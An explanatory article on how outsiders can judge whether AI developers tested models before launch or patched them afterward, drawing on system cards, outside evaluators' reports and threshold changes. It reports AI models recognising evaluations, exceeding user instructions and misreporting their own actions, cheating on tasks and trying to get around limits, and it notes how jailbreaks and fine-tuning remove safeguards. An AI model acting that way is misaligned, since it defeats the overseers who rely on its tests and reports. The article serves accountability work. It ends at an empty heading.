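# How to tell whether an AI developer tested a model before launch or fixed it after something went wrong

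## What separates testing before launch from patching after an incident?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do safety work both before and after release. In pre-launch testing, a developer tests a model and its safeguards early enough for the results to inform the release. In a post-incident patch, the developer changes a released system because somebody reported a fault in it or a way around its protections. A patch comes too late for the first person who runs into a fault, whom a pre-launch test could have protected.

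Companies announce both pre-launch testing and post-incident fixes as safety work, often in similar words. The records that would distinguish them mostly stay inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers safeguard and evaluate most advanced models. Outsiders have to infer the order of events from what becomes public, which is easier if they know how a release normally goes.

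### From training run to update

A developer first collects and cleans a large body of text, images and other data, then trains a base model on it for weeks or months. In post-training, staff refine the base model with example answers and rewards for good outputs. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. Testing therefore starts well before the product is finished. Along the way, developers save snapshots of the model at different points in training, and the snapshot that testers examined may differ from the one that users get.

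OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full list of the checks the company runs on an update to ChatGPT. Staff test the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts that measure qualities such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced employees chat with it and judge how it feels. Safety evaluations cover malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide, and for its most capable models OpenAI adds red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users and monitors their ratings and how they use it. Some of these tests are launch-blocking, meaning that OpenAI's own rules bar the release of a model that fails them, while others only track progress.

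Models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This recognition may change how a model behaves, so a good test score may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one response, called deployment simulation. The company takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's answer, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new answers go wrong. OpenAI can then check this forecast after launch.

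A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists user monitoring among the available measures. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

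The developer then decides whether to launch the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* divides the company's work into three stages (anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; decide), and findings at any stage can go to senior decision-makers. At a major launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, results and safeguards.

A developer can release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 (the learned numbers that make up the model) over nine months, starting with less powerful versions, which left time to notice problems before the full version came out. People called this staged release, a term that has since become vaguer, according to the forum post *Staged release*. Today it may just mean starting with a small share of users or a few chosen partners.

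After launch, the developer monitors use, collects complaints and makes changes. For example, it can patch the model or roll it back, which means replacing the released version with the earlier one. Checking whether a patch fixed more than the reported case requires held-out variants, which are versions of the known failure that nobody used in building the fix.

### Two dates that "before launch" runs together

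Someone identifies a hazard on one date, and the developer builds a remedy on another. Each date can fall before or after the launch, which gives four combinations.

Sometimes a developer finds a possible problem and addresses it before launch. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In other cases, the developer learns of the problem and fixes it after launch. Suppose nobody at a company has thought of requests written in Morse code, a user discovers that they get past the model's refusals, and the company then trains the model to refuse them too. This is an ordinary patch, and it is not by itself a reason to fault the company.

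A developer can also have a remedy in place before anyone discovers the hazard. An attacker might invent a role-play story that no tester ever tried and use it to get a model to write a recipe for a poison. A classifier that screens the model's answers may still block the recipe. The developer didn't foresee this particular trick, but it expected refusal training to fail sometimes and built a second layer for that case. A rehearsed rollback procedure works in the same way.

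The remaining combination is a hazard that was known before launch but not fixed until something went wrong. Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, staff had discussed the risk that the model would flatter users, but no launch test measured it. Self-driving cars provide a clearer case. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe two crashes involving the same driving system. The first, in 2023, was fatal and involved a parked fire truck with its lights on. The second, in 2025, was potentially fatal and involved a parked school bus with its lights on. They infer from the lack of further fire-truck crashes that the maker had patched that scenario, but they cite no record of the fix. Both crashes involved a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with pedestrians likely nearby, and a 2017 guidebook from the US road safety regulator had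 already listed detecting and responding to such vehicles among the core requirements for automated driving. If the inference is right, the maker fixed the problem only after the first crash, and only for fire trucks.

Safety work is anticipatory if it begins before a given failure has appeared in use, and reactive if it begins because the failure appeared. The same step can be anticipatory for one failure and reactive for another. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That description is fair for the next model, but the delay also followed months of alarm over models that had broken into other companies' systems during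 tests, and it looks like a reaction to those incidents.

### When testing is adequate

A developer can run many tests and learn little from them. Testing is adequate when it covers the foreseeable hazards, is done on the system as shipped, and can change the decision to release.

Testing for foreseeable hazards is a much lower standard than testing for every hazard. A hazard counts as foreseeable if it had already appeared in official guidance, published research, an earlier model or the developer's own discussions. The parked school bus meets that definition, but a role-play trick that nobody had ever tried may not. Tests will still miss some hazards because people tend to write them for failures they already have in mind. Deployment simulation avoids some of this bias by drawing on ordinary conversations, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000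 messages, so rare and grave hazards still need their own tests. A red team's failure to find problems also does not establish that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little time or access.

The words "as shipped" matter because people use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access. Testing a model without safeguards indicates how dangerous it could be if they failed, and testing the complete system indicates whether they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should run and report both tests. The researchers asked four public models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, and two from OpenAI, o1 and GPT-4o, scored highest, at 70–75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone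 building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two about equally dangerous. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, since the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and used the chemistry scores as a stand-in for testing them. A developer can also accidentally fail to test what it ships, if it keeps training the model after the tests and releases a later snapshot.

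Adequate testing must also be able to change the launch decision. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a process in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are missing. Without some arrangement like this, even a careful test may not affect the launch. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that it had used its evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. The same tests would count toward adequacy if failing them delayed the release. This condition is the hardest to check from outside. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before a release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

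Even adequate testing does not make a product safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws a comparison with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines against bird strikes before release, but they treat this as one of many steps in the argument that the engine is safe. The rest of the argument depends on careful decisions before and throughout development. For an AI developer, one such decision is to change training so that the model learns less about chemical or biological weapons.

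### What a sign is worth

Outsiders rarely see directly whether a company met the three conditions. They see signs: a document, a delay, an odd new refusal. A sign counts in favor of adequate testing only so far as it is likelier to appear after adequate testing than without it. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and it acts on odds:

*odds after the sign = odds before × (probability of the sign with adequate testing ÷ probability of the sign without it)*

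Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a company tested a new model adequately. The company publishes a system card on launch day. If 95% of companies that tested adequately would do this, and 70% of those that did not, the ratio is 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.36, and the observer's probability rises from 50% to about 58%. Suppose instead that the company withholds the model because it failed its tests. If this happens in 20% of cases with adequate testing, since most models pass, and in 2% of cases without it, since a company that tests little will seldom find a reason to withhold one, the ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 1, and the probability rises to about 91%.

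The same invented figures can be used to weigh the absence of a sign. A missing system card has a ratio of 5 ÷ 30, which lowers even odds to 1 to 6, or about 14%, so the card is informative mainly when it is missing. Releasing a model has a ratio of 80 ÷ 98, which only lowers the probability from 50% to 45%, so an observer learns little unless the company withholds the model.

Much of the gap between the two signs comes from how much a company gives up to produce each one. In 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied what it calls costly signals in AI, which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to make good on them. A careless company can write a system card at little expense, but it has to give up revenue to hold back a finished product. OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September 2026 because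 the model sometimes went further in tests than users had told it to and then misreported its own actions, according to press reports summarized in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The news broke one day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That is a bad time for a company to have less to show. How much weight to give a real case like this is still a matter of judgment. If companies often shelved disappointing products and gave safety as the reason, the ratio would be well below ten.

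Multiplying the ratios for several signs is a mistake unless the signs are independent of each other. The Royal Statistical Society (2002) objected to a well-known version of this mistake in the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother whose conviction for murdering her two infants was later quashed. A medical witness had taken an estimate of how often a cot death occurs in a family like hers and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. That calculation is valid only if cot deaths within a family are independent.

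It is easy to make the same error with launch-day material. Ten documents with a ratio of 1.36 each would multiply to odds of about 21 to 1, twice the weight of the withheld model, though one communications team may have produced all ten from one template. An observer should weigh each further sign by how much more likely adequate testing makes it, given the signs already counted. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The card and the decision to withhold the model both resulted from the same tests, so an observer who has given full weight to one should add only a little for the other.

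The same company can test a model before launch and patch it afterward. "Our evals won't catch everything," OpenAI wrote in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which developers keep updating their models as attackers find new weaknesses. The number of patches is a poor guide to whether a developer tested, since a popular product draws more attacks and reports than an obscure one. It is more useful to ask what proportion of the faults that surfaced after launch the developer had already listed, and what proportion had a remedy in place at launch. For faults without a remedy at launch, the question is whether work on one began before or after the first report.

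## What in the launch documents shows that testing came first?

For most launches, the system card is the most detailed account of testing available to outsiders. The company selling the model writes it, and readers cannot rerun most of the tests. But they can check whether the dates are consistent, which version of the model the company tested, and whether the card includes results the company had reason to leave out.

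### Dates, versions and conditions

The publication date is the easiest item to check. Anthropic published a 232-page system card for Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, the day the model went on general release, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Testing a model and writing 232 pages about it takes more than a day, so much of the work must have come before the launch. The date does not show whether the results arrived in time to affect the launch, because a company can set a launch date months ahead, test in the last week and write up whatever it finds.

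A system card should also identify the snapshot that the company tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, one of the long reviews of system cards on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of the versions it sampled: partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version, which complies with harmful requests instead of refusing them. Results from partly trained snapshots are good evidence that testing began before training ended, but a reader also needs results from the final model.

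Developers sometimes use one version's test results to judge another. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) mostly relies on that model's results to judge GPT-5.5 Pro as well, because Pro only adds more parallel computation on each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risk, so readers interested in Pro have to check which results came from Pro itself.

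Scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts the company used, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether people or another model graded the answers. The model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, can matter just as much. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. Developers who build other products on the model write their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get the fix. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives results both with and without the claude.ai prompt, so readers can see how much of the good behavior depends on it.

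### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, March 2025) gives the full argument behind the chemistry comparison of o1 and GPT-4o described earlier. The paper calls a test of the model without safeguards "pre-mitigation" and a test with them "post-mitigation".

The pre-mitigation test matters even when the safeguards are good, because attackers can get around them. They can find a jailbreak, steal the model's weights, or train the refusals away through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data.

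The implications of each result depend on the other. If a model has little dangerous capability and reliably refuses dangerous requests, Bowen and colleagues think it is likely safe even to publish its weights. If it has little dangerous capability but often complies, it may be safe to release, though the developer needs better safeguards before building anything more capable. A dangerously capable model that reliably refuses may be suitable for a controlled online service if the company protects the weights. A dangerously capable model that often complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

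The paper is about policy, but its proposal also helps establish the order of events. A result without safeguards, published at launch, shows that the developer had already looked for the hazard. Adding a result with safeguards shows that, before launch, the hazard had been found and someone had built and tested a remedy.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the companies' documents, they found that only OpenAI's card for o1 gave detailed results of both kinds.

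| Company and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed scores and methods | Detailed scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | A statement that refusals had increased, without specific rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence reporting no meaningful help to malicious users, version unclear | The same sentence |
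| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | A brief check on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Vague terms made some of these disclosures hard to use. Anthropic did not say how often a "low-refusal" model refuses. Meta said it ran some cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests, so some safeguards were evidently still active. Google's omission mattered because the company let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

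One objection is that a company needs only one sound argument for safety. Refusals hardly matter if the model can't do anything dangerous, nor does hidden knowledge if the model refuses reliably. Bowen and colleagues reply that measuring both still helps with planning. Refusal rates on a harmless model indicate whether the safeguards are ready for a dangerous one, and capability scores indicate how bad a failure would be. Another objection is that a version without safeguards is a security risk because someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend tight access controls. Where publishing results would be dangerous, they recommend that companies share the results confidentially with a government institute, which could publish a summary.

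The survey covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and practice has changed since. For example, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares a version of the model trained only to be helpful with the fully trained one.

### Thresholds set in advance

The case study in the same paper is a good illustration of why a company should choose its thresholds before it sees the scores. On the chemistry questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, against 70–75% for o1 and GPT-4o. If a score above 60% is unacceptable, GPT-4o's readiness to comply means that OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards before any deployment. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. The models are the same in both cases. (The compliance rates rest on only 39 questions, so they are rough.)

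A company that sets its threshold after seeing the scores can therefore pick one that gives the result it wants. Readers can check for this by comparing the card with a written policy that has an earlier date. Anthropic has such a policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and its card for Claude Opus 4.8, released earlier in 2026, is a useful test of this method.

One threshold in the policy concerns models that could help people make novel biological or chemical weapons. It used to cover models that could significantly help such people, but now covers models that could stand in for experts whose skills only a few people in the world have. Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the change raises the threshold, and that knowing the model fell short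 of the new threshold doesn't tell readers whether it reached the old one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, makes the same complaint and points out that the policy calls the change a revision.

A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as learning that rare expertise is the main obstacle to building the weapon in question. But when the revision comes at about the same time as a model that might have crossed the old threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the company understood the risk better or changed the threshold so that the model would fall below it. It would help if the company reported the result under both the old and new wordings.

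### Admissions and corrections

Unflattering results make a card more credible, because a company using the card mainly as advertising would tend to leave them out. An admission counts for more when it weakens the company's main claim about safety, since a company can admit to several small faults and omit a large one.

In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic repeated its assessment that Fable 5 posed a very low misalignment risk, meaning the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In September, after the company had disclosed several incidents, its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The higher rating makes the September card more credible, but it also suggests that the earlier assessment was too optimistic, since the incidents revealed something that the tests had not.

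Companies also edit cards after publishing them, and a dated log lets readers see what changed. The log in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) records a correction about ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles for testing reasoning. Anthropic had originally written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test puzzles. The company also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a separate set that it had not used in training.

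Most of the edits logged in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) are trivial, such as lowering one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. But on February 10, 2026, Anthropic changed the card's description of a commitment from covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to covering "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it was restoring the commitment's original wording, but the added word allows it to decide later that a given model isn't a frontier model. An earlier copy of the card has no edit log at the start, so it is worth saving a card on launch day if you expect to rely on it. Edits can also follow changes to the product, as when Anthropic updated its Fable 5 card to note that some passages concerned a previous version of the safeguards.

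### Late and missing cards

In the spring and summer of 2025, three companies released important models without a card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on April 16. Google said that the first release was experimental, that the card would come when the model was generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety, including by red teaming. Although Google called the release experimental, the public could use the model before the card was published.

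OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, the company said the model had performed about as well as GPT-4o on the standard safety tests. OpenAI's reason depends on the word "frontier", which Anthropic later inserted into its Opus 4.6 card. A company that promises to document its frontier models decides for itself which models qualify.

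xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Its model card has the date August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results.

Bowen and colleagues noted a similar delay with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. They found that OpenAI had rated the underlying model, o3, "medium" risk and promised a system card for later. OpenAI launched the tool on February 2, 2025, and published the card on February 25.

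None of these delays proves that the company skipped its tests. Different people often do the testing and the writing, and lawyers or security staff may hold up a document long after the results are in. OpenAI almost certainly did some kind of assessment before rating o3 as medium risk. Still, a late card is weaker evidence of testing before launch than a prompt one with identical contents, because the company may have run some of the tests after the release. Only dates for the tests themselves would rule this out. A late card also means that nobody outside the company can point out a missing test until people are already using the model.

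In two cases from 2026, part of the documentation came out after the original card. The log for Opus 4.6 begins on February 6, so the card was public by then, and Anthropic published a companion document, the model's Sabotage Risk Report, on February 10. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card on April 24 to describe the safeguards for customers using the model through its API, the interface that lets other software call it. An update like this may simply accompany a later stage of the release, so the relevant comparison is between its date and the date those customers got access.

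A company can publish a card on time and still have used weak tests, the wrong snapshot or a threshold that it had recently moved. According to longform.social, Anthropic acknowledged in the 232-page Opus 4.7 card that it had carried out its alignment assessment under time pressure. Mowshowitz argued that most of the Opus 4.6 card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. If the two models share a blind spot, the grader may miss the same faults as the model it is grading. In his review of the GPT-5.5 card, Mowshowitz also doubted that OpenAI's tests would catch new dangers. These are one critic's judgments, and he thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine.

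### Reading the card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) has the same date. The outside testing gives a better estimate of when the work began. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models handle long and difficult tasks, had access to the model for 10 business days to evaluate it before the release. That access must have started by September 8, so at least some testing began at least two weeks before the public got the model.

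The thresholds also predate the card. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could help with making known chemical or biological weapons, which its policy calls CB-1, but had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Its reason was that the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. The phrase about substituting for expertise comes from the newer wording of the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to both the weapons threshold and the one for automating AI research. So Anthropic had set these thresholds before the launch, but because the wording changed, a reader cannot directly compare the verdict on Opus 5.5 with verdicts from early 2026.

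On AI research, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR described its own work more cautiously, saying it had collected evidence about research capabilities, partly through five tasks, but had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off. The two accounts are compatible, but METR's work supports the threshold decision less than a quick reader of the card might think.

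The card contains results from several configurations. For a test of covert influence operations, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant, which was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 without its extra production safeguards as an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. In that setting, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

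That worrying result does not describe the finished product. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic also redirects most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who asks Opus 5.5 for help with hacking may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, so only a test of the whole system, including the redirection, would measure what help that person could get.

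Anthropic included other unflattering results. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless answers than Opus 5 to single requests, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs, and it got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The company also admitted that its cybersecurity classifiers block too many legitimate requests, which it accepts for now in exchange for a wider margin against jailbreaks. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions none of this and describes the model as the strongest yet on the company's automated behavioral audit. The regressions and the audit result can both be true because they measure different things, but someone who read only the announcement would get a more favorable impression of the model.

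In that audit, which simulated nearly 2,000 scenarios, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026). But the company also saw signs that the model often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the 85% drop may therefore have occurred because the model recognized the tests. The August risk report had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

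Outsiders can't confirm several other points. They can't tell from the name "Claude Opus 5.5" whether the model customers use today is the snapshot that Anthropic and METR tested. Only Anthropic has the data behind its internal measures of research speed. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked. Because the model passed, outsiders can't tell from its card whether Anthropic would have delayed the launch if the model had failed.

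### Scores for disclosure

Checking cards one at a time is slow, but several groups publish scores that compare companies. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 2024 average was 58, but the drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains.

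The index measures openness in general. It has traditionally given points for information about training data and computing power as well as about the model and its use, so a company can score highly without having tested early or well. It also scores one flagship model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI, so the index did not score GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, two of the models whose documentation caused the most concern that year. It did score Gemini 2.5, but months after Google had supplied the missing card.

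Whether a company takes part also affects its score. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the index team prepared them for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. In the 2024 edition, companies that took part published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures are a benefit of the index, but they mean part of a score can reflect what a company revealed when researchers asked, long after the launch. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team states that it had finalized every score before then and that another author independently reviewed his contributions.

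The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, is broader. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The experts relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so they faced the same gaps as any other outsider. The overall grade also combines the quality of current testing with other factors, such as a company's plans for controlling much more powerful systems. It is therefore some evidence of a company's general conduct, but very little help in determining whether the company tested a particular model before launch.

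A 2026 report from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, covers how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote the report, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for evidence of practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. These disclosures cannot show when testing took place, but without them outsiders have little to compare with the predictions in a system card.

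## How much do outside testers and their time with the model add?

When an outside organization tests a model before launch and publishes its own account, readers have a source for the dates besides the company's system card. Outside testers may also catch faults the company missed, because they bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). How much they can learn depends heavily on their terms of access, which the company largely sets.

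### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test advanced models before release. So do METR and Apollo Research, a British organization that looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Developers also pay commercial firms to attack their models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and usage credits, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

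Testers usually reach the model over the internet, through an API. What they can learn depends first on which snapshot they get and whether its safeguards are on. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final snapshot and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests OpenAI had removed some safeguards. Outside testers can also test the safeguards themselves, as CAISI has done for Claude Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to give government partners early access to both models and safeguards when a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security.

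METR also had Sol's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer, which can reveal things the answer leaves out. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when METR evaluated GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Only the developer can answer some questions, such as whether training gave the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, lists OpenAI's assurances on such points. METR assumed they were true without verifying them, so part of this outside evaluation rests on OpenAI's word.

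Outside testers may also need the developer's approval to publish. METR evaluated both Codex-Max and Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

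METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several AI companies, has a footnote, noted by a reader who commented on it, acknowledging that a company could leave the process at any time without the public knowing. An unfavorable report might therefore never appear, and outsiders can't tell a company that never agreed to a review from one that withdrew partway through. METR stands by its conclusions, but it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

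### What METR had in five evaluations

Dates of access are often hard to find. METR (2026) explained in a post on confidentiality that it restricts information about unreleased models, including evaluation timelines, to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. For the five evaluations below, METR or its staff later made some of the terms public. The details for GPT-4.5 come from Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's page, and the details about redactions for GPT-5 come from Lucas Sato of METR.

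| Model and date of METR's report | What METR had | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 27, 2025 | An earlier snapshot and some technical information | Access began a week before release | The tested snapshot was not the released one |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Reasoning text and answers to a checklist | Interim report to OpenAI on August 1 | METR redacted details of the checklist and some reasoning extracts |
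| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 19, 2025 | Two snapshots, reasoning text and answers to a checklist | Two weeks from November 4 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26, 2026 | Final snapshot, "railfree" version and reasoning text | No dates given | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | Access before release | 10 business days | Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off |

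The log for Codex-Max is the most detailed, and it shows that two weeks overstates the time METR had. METR received an early snapshot on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second one was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that snapshot and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Except where METR refers to the early snapshot, the results in its report date from after this warning. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14 and published on November 19. It therefore had at most a week to produce its main results, and only two days before the preliminary report.

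It also matters whether an outside report examines the model or a document about it. Claude Opus 4.6 was public by early February 2026, and on March 12 METR published a review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on the model. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the report, which the public did not. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it came about five weeks too late to count as testing before launch.

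### Less time, and harder tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months with OpenAI's models now had days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Between the two reports, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned that without hard constraints companies could easily talk themselves into cutting tests a little short to keep up with rivals, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

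In July 2026 some testers again said they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. METR's own dates don't show a steady decline in testing time. It had a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, two weeks with Codex-Max that autumn and 10 business days with Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR may get better terms than smaller testers, and five evaluations are too few to show whether there is a trend.

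The same two weeks may also accomplish less than they used to. In earlier evaluations, testers mostly asked the model a question and judged the answer, while current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps, as OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside testing. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) for each attempt at a task. One attempt at each of METR's 170 tasks could use as many as 5.4 billion tokens, though many tasks are short and need far fewer. Testers told Axios that they often share a single API connection with a usage cap, which they reach quickly. With a low cap, a tester may learn less in two weeks than they would in three days without one.

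Good tests are also getting more expensive to build. Axios reports that a client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

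Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who complains publicly about having only three days with a model may lose access to the next one.

### When a short test is enough

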